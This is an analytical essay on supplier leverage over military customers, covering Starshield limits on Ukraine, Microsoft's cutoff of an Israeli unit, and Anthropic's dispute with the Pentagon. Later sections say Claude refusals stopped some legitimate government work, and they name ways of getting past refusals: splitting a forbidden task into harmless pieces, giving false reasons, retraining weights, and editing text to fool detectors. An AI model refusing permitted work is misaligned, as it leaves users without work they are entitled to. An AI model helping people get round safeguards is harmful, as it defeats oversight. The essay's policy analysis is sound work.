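On the night of October 13, 2026, Starshield terminals on fast-moving Ukrainian drones and vehicles began losing their connections without warning. Reported speed limits over the next few days ranged from 60 to 160 kilometers per hour. On the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71% below the previous month's average, according to figures from a Ukrainian open-source project that Kuragina cites. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

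The restrictions ended on October 24, but Zelensky announced on November 12 that they had returned. *Ukraine hit by new "systematic" Starshield restrictions, says Zelensky* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying these were "not random errors". By late November the limits applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to a senior Ukrainian military source cited in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026). The limits were still causing heavy drone losses and canceled missions.

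It isn't clear who decided to limit Ukraine's use of Starshield. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two American officials and a Western one who said the order came from the White House. A senior American official replied that the president had never made such a request, which leaves open whether someone else in the White House did. Musk said the US government owned and controlled Starshield. But CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reports that the decision was Musk's. Zelensky has appealed to the United States and SpaceX to lift the limits.

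The restrictions began while Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. He blamed the attacks for high energy prices before the November midterm elections. If the restrictions were meant to stop the attacks, they were poorly suited to that purpose, because the refineries are in Russia and the restrictions disrupted drones over Ukrainian territory, including interceptors that shoot down Russian attack drones. A satellite operator can measure how fast a terminal is moving, but can't tell from speed alone whether the drone carrying it is attacking a depot or defending a power station.

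### Enforcing a limit or applying pressure

A supplier can use the same dependence to enforce a promise about how its product is used or to demand something unrelated. One way to tell which it is doing is to check whether it objected to something the user was doing with the product.

| Cutoff | Who decided | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian spare parts, 1979 | US government | Response to the embassy seizure |
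| Turkish F-35s, 2019 | US government, with partners' support | Protecting the jet's secrets |
| Starlink near Kherson, 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters; SpaceX disputes the report | Unclear |
| Starlink on attack drones, 2023 | SpaceX | Limiting use |
| Imagery and intelligence for Ukraine, 2025 | US government | Pressure to negotiate |
| Unregistered Starlink terminals, 2026 | Ukraine and SpaceX | Excluding unauthorized users |
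| Starshield speed limits, 2026 | Disputed between the White House and Musk | Unclear, but probably political pressure |

Of these cases, only the 2023 drone limit was clearly about what an authorized user did with the product. Biden's 2024 hold on bombs that Israel might have used in Rafah belongs in the same category. These few cases aren't a representative sample, but they show that a supplier can have a great deal of leverage and seldom apply it to enforce limits on use.

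Using leverage for purposes other than enforcing end-use terms also makes later enforcement harder. A buyer that has seen a supplier cut off an ally over an unrelated dispute has good reason to avoid depending on that supplier, even if the buyer intends to keep all its promises about use.

### Buyers look for alternatives

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that coercion encourages customers to leave, and that they leave faster when it is repeated. Its example is GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis afterwards. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a similar reaction to the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

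The 2025 pause made some F-35 customers reconsider. National Security Journal names Portugal and Canada. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) quotes Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, as saying that Germany might consider canceling its contract if the United States restricted German jets.

Some governments went beyond reconsidering:

- In May 2025 the EU created a €150 billion loan program for arms purchases, which generally limits parts from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few closely linked countries to 35% of a product's cost. For complex systems, the manufacturer must also be free to change the design without another country's permission.
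- In June 2025 France agreed to spend up to €1 billion over ten years on military use of OneWeb, a satellite network that belongs to the French company Eutelsat.
- In August 2025 Spain ruled out the F-35 in favor of European fighters.
- In September 2025 Denmark chose a French-Italian air defense system over the American Patriot.

These decisions had motives besides distrust of the United States. Danish officials cited price and delivery time, and European governments also wanted to support their own industries. Some governments also kept buying American weapons. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy 12 more F-35s, and a month after rejecting the Patriot, Denmark ordered 16 more. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defense institute, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

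Satellite communications are just as hard to replace. The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026) reports that OneWeb is poorly suited to front-line use and that IRIS², the EU's planned network, is years away. After the October restrictions, *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives* (Novelly and Demarest, 2026) described a European search for other systems. In December, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reported that militaries were still urgently looking for alternatives.

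A supplier can therefore use its leverage several times before its customers can leave. But customers don't always need to copy the whole product to do so. Kuragina thinks Ukraine's most realistic option is to combine several communications channels with more autonomous drones. If a drone can find its target without a satellite link, the satellite operator can't hinder it by slowing the connection.

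## Software and AI suppliers that enforced limits on a military customer

In 2025 Microsoft enforced a limit on an authorized military customer by cutting off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the Pentagon's use of its AI models, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. CTech reports that "a million calls an hour" was the unit's unofficial mantra for its collection goals.

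Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use. On August 15 it announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm. An earlier review had missed the problem, and in May Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in the Gaza war.

The reviewers did not open the recordings, although these were reportedly on Microsoft's computers. According to CTech, they examined the company's corporate records, financial statements, contracts and internal correspondence. Microsoft's president explained in Smith (2025), *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company does not look at customers' content in this type of investigation. He credited The Guardian with information that Microsoft could not get itself.

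The business records still supported parts of the newspaper's story. They showed that Israel's defense ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as Microsoft's AI services. Like the proposed audits of cloud computing capacity, they recorded how much the customer used but not what for.

On September 25, Smith announced that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" a set of services, including some cloud storage and AI, to one unit of the ministry. He said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel, and the rest of the Israeli military remained a customer. SC Media notes that a second outside review of Microsoft's contracts was still under way. The Associated Press had reported that the ministry also used Azure to translate communications and to support AI systems tied to air strikes.

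Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands before Microsoft acted, within days of the first story, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. Lawfare cites Israeli news reports in which military officials said the unit had expected the cutoff and backed up its data. The officials had reason to play down the damage, but the unit had seven weeks' warning and could easily have made copies.

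Microsoft might have kept more leverage by freezing the files in August. But that would have locked a government out of its own intelligence records because of a newspaper story, and would probably have made other governments reluctant to store anything with Microsoft. The cutoff forced the unit to find another host and other AI tools for this work, but it probably did not end the surveillance.

### The limits Anthropic kept

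American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The fullest public account of the later dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin describes how the arrangement worked. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited two things:

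- mass surveillance of Americans
- lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without human control

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not change it or turn it off. Claude Gov did include a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

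At first, the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That fall the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions, but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

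The Pentagon grew more suspicious that winter after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, thought the question raised doubts about whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

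Anthropic couldn't have learned about the operation from its own logs because it had none. Its executive asked the customer's side what had happened, as an arms exporter's embassy might do after reading a troubling report. The Pentagon later cited the question as evidence against the company.

### The Pentagon's response

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

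Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said they were "very close".

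No arms buyer in the earlier cases could do this to its supplier. Turkey closed American bases after the 1975 embargo, but it couldn't order American companies to stop dealing with each other. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the government's measures. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and Lin noted that the government had not rebutted this estimate.

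Officials elsewhere in the government remained interested in Anthropic's products. In April the company discussed its new Mythos model with the White House, and, according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun using it.

### The argument over a supplier's veto

Hegseth objected mainly that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He believed the president and the American people should make these decisions, rather than "unelected tech executives". Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and a contractor that adds its own limits isn't accountable to voters or commanders.

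The Pentagon also worried that an officer responding to an attack might have no time to ask Anthropic for an exception to one of its limits. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. Claude's training also makes it refuse some tasks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that such built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble because it was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

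Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier the military depends on creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations and accepted that the military makes military decisions. He added that the company would help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

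Allison-Hope and Levine object to "all lawful use" as a standard for any government. They argue that national law can fall short of international human rights standards, and that a government may show that it doesn't intend to follow its own law. They add that a company that accepts "all lawful use" in the United States will find it harder to refuse other governments the same terms.

The Pentagon has a strong argument for buying from another supplier, and Anthropic conceded that the Pentagon was free to do so. "Veto" fits the real-time call that Michael described and, to some extent, the refusals that come from training. It fits the contract terms less well, because Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was obeying them. The Pentagon's argument also isn't a reason for a company that makes office software for a defense contractor to stop using Claude.

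### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can review designations under the newer law, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one there and one in California. In the California case, Judge Lin blocked the measures before her on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the newer law and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25.

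| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also manipulation of a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
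| Advance notice | The government had to give it | Notice afterwards was enough, given the urgency |
| Result | Designation void | Designation stands |

Lin read the older law as aimed at hidden tampering, such as malicious code. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not doing anything hidden. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures, although the law required him to.

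Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the newer law's broader definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law's definition. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson noted that "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law alongside words like "sabotage", and argued that it should cover only deceptive acts, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of a restriction. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

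The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and the different wording of the two laws doesn't fully explain that disagreement. Lin relied on a post in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and a memo in which Michael said the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but saw no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion. Both explanations have some support, since Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, but the measures he announced three days later went far beyond ending a contract.

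The technical question was whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that the company might shut the model off during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to models already running. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the risk from new versions was sufficient, since Anthropic shapes each one through training and the Pentagon can't use models that "remain trapped in amber". Aircraft makers have the same kind of leverage through software updates.

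The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before using it. Such tests would probably reveal a model that refused a whole category of tasks, but they might miss a subtler change. Lin pointed out that many technology suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update.

A supplier that can't enforce its limits has to trust the customer to follow them. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Pentagon can call limits built into the product a supply chain risk, even when the supplier has been open about them.

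### What each side could do in December 2026

The California ruling struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's order. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit left in place the separate label that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. A defense contractor could therefore still use Claude for unrelated business.

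Some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* summarizes advice from lawyers at Blank Rome, who suggest that contractors consider whether to do so. A company with a large Pentagon contract may find stopping simpler than proving that it never used Claude on that contract.

A week after the California ruling, the administration was "not entirely aligned" on how to treat Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June.

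Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

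The petition still appeared to be pending in early December, so the label remained in force. The government planned to appeal the California ruling, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Either result could therefore change.

### The terms other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its agreement allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI relies on the cloud-only arrangement, monitoring and cleared staff described earlier to keep that use within limits.

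In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI had just won business that his own company had lost, and neither company has published evidence that would settle whether he was right.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, OpenAI can detect misuse better than Anthropic could. Anthropic's contract ruled out two uses outright, but the company could not see what the Pentagon did. OpenAI accepted broader wording and says it can monitor and filter requests. However, monitoring helps a supplier enforce a limit only if the contract lets the supplier object to what it finds. If the Pentagon used an OpenAI model to analyze large amounts of legally purchased data about Americans, OpenAI might notice, but government lawyers could argue that the use was lawful. It may also be impossible to tell from a filtered request whose records are involved or whether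 a human will approve a strike.

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Under his January order, any company that signs a new AI contract with the department is supposed to accept "any lawful use", regardless of its public usage policy. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, which build rival models, objected to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists a brief supporting the company that they signed in their personal capacities.

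Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation. A designated company would lose Pentagon business and can lose other customers too. That risk gives suppliers a reason not to ask about an operation that troubles them, even quietly.

The same terms may spread to civilian agencies. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted rules that would require AI suppliers to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft would also make the license "irrevocable", according to Allison-Hope and Levine. If that wording survives, a supplier that discovered a use it considered wrong but could not show to be illegal might have no contractual right to cut off some services as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

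## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

This table puts the four questions to all ten cases.

| Case | What the buyer promised | What the supplier could see | What happened after a breach | Leverage the supplier still had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use certificates | No re-export; sometimes a stated use | Documents, sometimes proof of delivery | Sweden suspended sales to Venezuela, but apparently not to India | Future sales |
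| Blue Lantern | To use the goods as licensed | Whether a few selected buyers were genuine | State denied licenses and flagged buyers | Strong before shipment, weak afterwards |
| Golden Sentry | Limits on purpose, transfer and security | Whether sensitive items were still in place | Many inquiries stalled or ended without a finding | Future sales and aid |
| Inspections after delivery | To keep the items and admit inspectors | Whether the items were on site | Switzerland briefly stopped new licenses for the UAE | Future sales |
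| Weapons traced in war zones | Not to pass weapons on | Where a few diverted weapons ended up | Eastern European sales to the United States continued | Future sales |
| Misuse by authorized buyers | Self-defense, or respect for the laws of war | News reports and the buyer's own account | A few suspensions, mostly narrow | Large, but costly to use |
| Software and AI models | Often only limits on who receives them | The exporter's own records | US authorities penalized exporters such as Cadence | None over copies, a lot over models on the developer's servers |
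| Spyware | To target only serious crime and terrorism | Logs, if the client handed them over | NSO disconnected some clients, by its own account | Disconnection |
| Spare parts, data and remote shutdown | Often nothing about the matter in dispute | Little, apart from the speed and location of connected terminals | Few of the cutoffs concerned misuse | Parts, data and connections |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | No mass surveillance; for Anthropic, also no lethal autonomous warfare | Business records for Microsoft, nothing for Anthropic | Microsoft cut off some services; nobody established a breach by the Pentagon | Services for Microsoft, new versions for Anthropic |

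In most of these cases, the supplier knew more about who held its product than about how it was used. Outsiders found many of the best-known breaches. A press photograph revealed the Swiss grenade in Syria, campaigners started the Heckler & Koch case, and The Guardian exposed Unit 8200's use of Azure. The public record probably exaggerates how much outsiders contribute, because journalists publish what they find, while governments usually don't publicize the bad sales they refuse.

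Suppliers were also more willing to act when they could keep the penalty small, as the United States did with cluster munitions for Israel and Microsoft did with Unit 8200. This is somewhat encouraging for AI developers, who can sometimes block a single account or type of request.

### Export controls as a model to copy

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) regard export controls as a partial success that AI governance should copy. They want universities, funders and other research institutions to have a formal veto over military uses of AI research. They also match each part of the export control system with an AI equivalent. For example, a buyer's end-use promise becomes a restriction in a research license, and an export audit becomes an audit of how someone has deployed an AI system.

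They credit export controls with delaying China's development of advanced chips and slowing the spread of encryption to hostile states, but give no source for either claim. Both claims are plausible, but they concern keeping a technology away from a rival, whereas a developer that sells to the Pentagon has already agreed to let the customer have its model. Arms export controls have a much weaker record of controlling what authorized customers do with what they buy.

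Their account of nuclear inspections is more relevant. They attribute the inspections' partial success to four features: states had to accept inspectors, the points of control were clear, violations had automatic consequences, and many countries enforced the rules together. "Automatic" is too strong, since they also acknowledge that powerful states can shield their allies from sanctions. Still, end-use monitoring of arms mostly lacks these features. Jordan kept Swiss inspectors away from some weapons, US officials let allegations lapse, and each exporter decides for itself whether to punish a buyer.

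Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) argues that the comparison with weapons control backfired on the AI companies. They had presented themselves as the responsible guardians of a dangerous technology, and the US government could agree about the danger but conclude that it should be the guardian. It's hard to tell how much this mattered, because the Pentagon's main stated complaint was about a contract term.

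### A company checking its own government

An arms exporter is usually a state that restricts a foreign buyer, but an AI developer that sells to its own government restricts a customer that can try to shut it out of other business, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

Some critics think a company should not set these limits at all. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, calls the practice "reverse regulation". He agrees with Anthropic's two limits but objects that nobody elected the company's leaders and that a new chief executive or board could quietly drop the limits. He also fears that private limits reduce the pressure on Congress to act. He points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 followed a Senate committee's exposure of domestic spying and the public anger it caused.

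Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, also objects to settling such questions through ad hoc bargaining. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarizes a similar proposal, in which Congress would set limits on military AI and the Pentagon would publish a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) adds that the governance gaps existed before the current administration and will outlast this dispute.

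Contracts also give a company little power over a government. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disputes the government's conduct usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. The Pentagon's AI deals may be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main purchasing rules. If so, the company has only the remedies it negotiated.

The main argument for company limits is that the law may permit serious harm. Allison-Hope and Levine cite the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should respect international human rights even where national law demands less. On this view, a company that foresees harm has its own responsibility, whatever Congress does.

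The comparison with arms exporters fails on authority, because an AI developer has far less power over its own government than an exporting state has over a foreign buyer. Gantt is right that a statute would be a firmer basis for lasting limits, since it would apply whichever company the Pentagon bought from. But a statute's penalties can go unused for decades, as those of the Arms Export Control Act have. A law on military AI would need to give officials access to records of how the AI is used and require them to check those records.

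It isn't clear that company limits make such a law less likely. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions in 2025, apparently without much public debate, which supports Gantt's concern. But Anthropic's refusal to drop them in 2026 led several of these writers to call for legislation.

### Seeing use as well as custody

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has a large advantage over arms exporters and weapons inspectors because it can record how customers use the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the ordinary commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

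But a developer can't always tell what a request is for. Suppose an analyst gives a model two lists of phone numbers and asks which numbers appear on both. The developer may not know whether the numbers belong to foreign spies or American protesters. Suppliers may also choose not to look. Microsoft did not open the Israeli recordings, and few governments would buy a service whose operator routinely read their files.

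The advantage disappears when a model runs on classified systems, as Anthropic's did at the Pentagon. The developer then lacks even the access of a weapons inspector, who can visit the armory.

For example, Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the war with Iran through Maven, a military system run by the contractor Palantir. IHRB's *Anthropic's line in the sand* says Anthropic should explain how the military used its models, or investigate if it doesn't know, and publish what it finds, as Microsoft did. This is a reasonable standard, but Microsoft had its own business records to examine. Anthropic would have to ask Palantir or the Pentagon, and the Pentagon had already used one such question as evidence against Anthropic.

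A developer can learn much more than an arms exporter about how its product is used when it runs the model itself, but less when the model runs on a classified system. Many of the most worrying military uses are likely to be classified.

### Looking for AI use in public documents

Outsiders may be able to find some evidence of government AI use without seeing anyone's logs. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) looked for AI-written text in 3,068 published government documents from ten American and Chinese sources. It used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote, and compared documents from 2024 through April 2026 with documents from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use.

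Pangram flagged almost nothing from 2021. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The average was 7% of each document's text across the Chinese sources and 5% across the American ones. These are the individual results that the authors highlight:

| Source | Average share of text flagged in 2026 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| China's internet regulator | 13% | 7–19% |
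| China's science and technology ministry | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 10% | 4–17% |
| News from DARPA, a Pentagon research agency | 8% | 0–20% |

The DARPA figure comes from only 13 documents, so it is very uncertain. Pangram found no sign of AI writing in the two American sources closest to AI policymaking, the White House science office and AI-related documents in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

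The method is cheap, and journalists, researchers or other governments could repeat it every month. It might be especially useful for monitoring the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which don't have to publish the inventories of AI uses that other federal agencies do. But people can edit text to fool a detector, researchers have done little independent testing of Pangram on Chinese text, and Pangram helped fund the study.

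A flagged essay in an army journal suggests that someone used AI to write it, but it doesn't show whose model the writer used or whether the army also uses AI to choose targets. This is a more basic problem for enforcing limits on use. Atkinson and O'Bryan consider reliable identification of models the most important improvement. With it, a developer could learn that an agency it had never supplied was using its model. That would be evidence of diversion, but purpose violations would remain as hard to see as before.

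### Withdrawing a model

A developer can shut off a model on its own servers almost at once. Anthropic disabled two models worldwide within hours in June 2026, whereas Iran kept flying F-14s for decades after the United States stopped supplying parts. The developer can restore access just as quickly, so it can suspend a customer temporarily during an investigation.

The customer may not let the supplier cut off access. Tillipman cites another Washington Post report that military commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude. According to the report, if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement. Tillipman also notes that termination comes too late to prevent the use that provoked it. Microsoft's cutoff also came too late, since Unit 8200 had probably moved its recordings by then.

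An F-14 wears out, but a copy of a model's weights works as well in its tenth year as in its first, provided the owner has suitable computers. Once a customer has a copy, the developer's remaining leverage is over new versions, as Anthropic's was at the Pentagon. If better models appear every few months, a customer that has lost access to them may fall behind quickly.

A developer has more leverage over a model on its own servers than an arms exporter has over weapons it has delivered. It has less over copied weights, which don't need spare parts from a supplier as the F-14 did.

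### Recognizing a forbidden use

An anti-tank missile has few uses, but a single AI model can translate a letter, summarize intercepted calls or suggest targets. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit accepted this range of uses as a reason for the Pentagon to exclude Claude entirely. In the majority's view, Defense Secretary Hegseth could avoid a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each of the department's main contractors.

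Limits on AI use are also hard to word. In March 2026, OpenAI announced an amendment saying that the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman warns that this word might exempt surveillance that happens as a by-product of another task. For example, an agency might ask a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and receive a detailed profile of an American relative. The California court's order shows that Anthropic similarly believed Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

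*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that policymakers concentrated too much on whether AI would help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Militaries were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. These uses rely on ordinary abilities, such as sorting data about people, so limiting computing power or the release of model weights does little to prevent them. The paper suggests removing personal data from the training data of commercial models and perhaps keeping military AI separate from commercial models altogether. This would avoid the need to recognize each forbidden use, but would be a drastic change for both the companies and the Pentagon.

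Arms agreements are often vague too, but Israel's written promise on cluster munitions was easier to apply than the general condition of "legitimate self-defense". More specific wording could help with AI as well. If someone kept a record of approvals, "no strike without approval by a named officer" would be easier to check than "no autonomous weapons". SIPRI suggests that governments could also add specific AI technologies, such as facial recognition, to their control lists.

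For end-use monitoring, AI is closely comparable to dual-use goods, such as AI chips and machine tools, but not to missiles. A general-purpose model is even harder to check than those goods because it can switch between permitted and forbidden work within seconds.

### Training a model to refuse

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the refusals still work on a classified system where the developer sees nothing. Allison-Hope and Levine include this kind of training among a company's responsibilities. Such training addresses the main weakness of arms agreements, that the supplier has to discover a breach before it can respond.

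The design of a weapon can enforce a limit on its use without an inspector, as with the air-to-air missiles for Saudi Arabia. An AI model's refusals can do this more flexibly, but less dependably. A user can divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces or give a false reason for it, and someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Refusals can also block legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found.

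The Pentagon may not accept any refusals. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth told the department to use models free from "usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work, and Tillipman thinks this can cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. A draft clause from the General Services Administration would also bar AI systems from refusing civilian agencies' requests because of the supplier's policies. OpenAI has kept its filters, but Tillipman says it is unclear what happens if they block a use the contract allows. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

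A model's ability to refuse requests is the clearest advantage that AI developers have over arms exporters. Refusals are most useful against requests whose content shows that they are forbidden, such as an order to select and attack people without human approval. They are much less useful when the same request could be lawful or unlawful depending on whose data it concerns. They also work best when the customer knows about them and has tested them, because an officer who first encounters one during an attack has good reason to distrust the supplier.

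### Going to another supplier

A supplier's threat to withdraw has little force if the customer doesn't need its product. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it could already turn to OpenAI, and Altman expected at least one other company, probably xAI, to effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken the threat further, much as foreign encryption products weakened American controls in the 1990s. Khlaaf and her coauthors add that keeping weights secret gives limited protection, because outsiders can still imitate a model through distillation.

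Replacing a model inside military systems still takes time, and the Pentagon allowed itself about six months to remove Anthropic's products. Chatham House notes that the US military reportedly used Anthropic's models in strikes on Iran just as its relationship with the company was breaking down. But a European air force would need much longer than six months to replace the F-35.

Substitutes weaken an AI developer's leverage more than that of a company selling advanced aircraft. Developers could reduce the problem by adopting the same limits, much as arms-exporting states coordinate through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" in every AI contract makes this harder, because a developer that keeps its limits risks losing work to one that doesn't. Even if all the leading developers agreed, an army could still use an open-weight model for any task the model did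 well enough.
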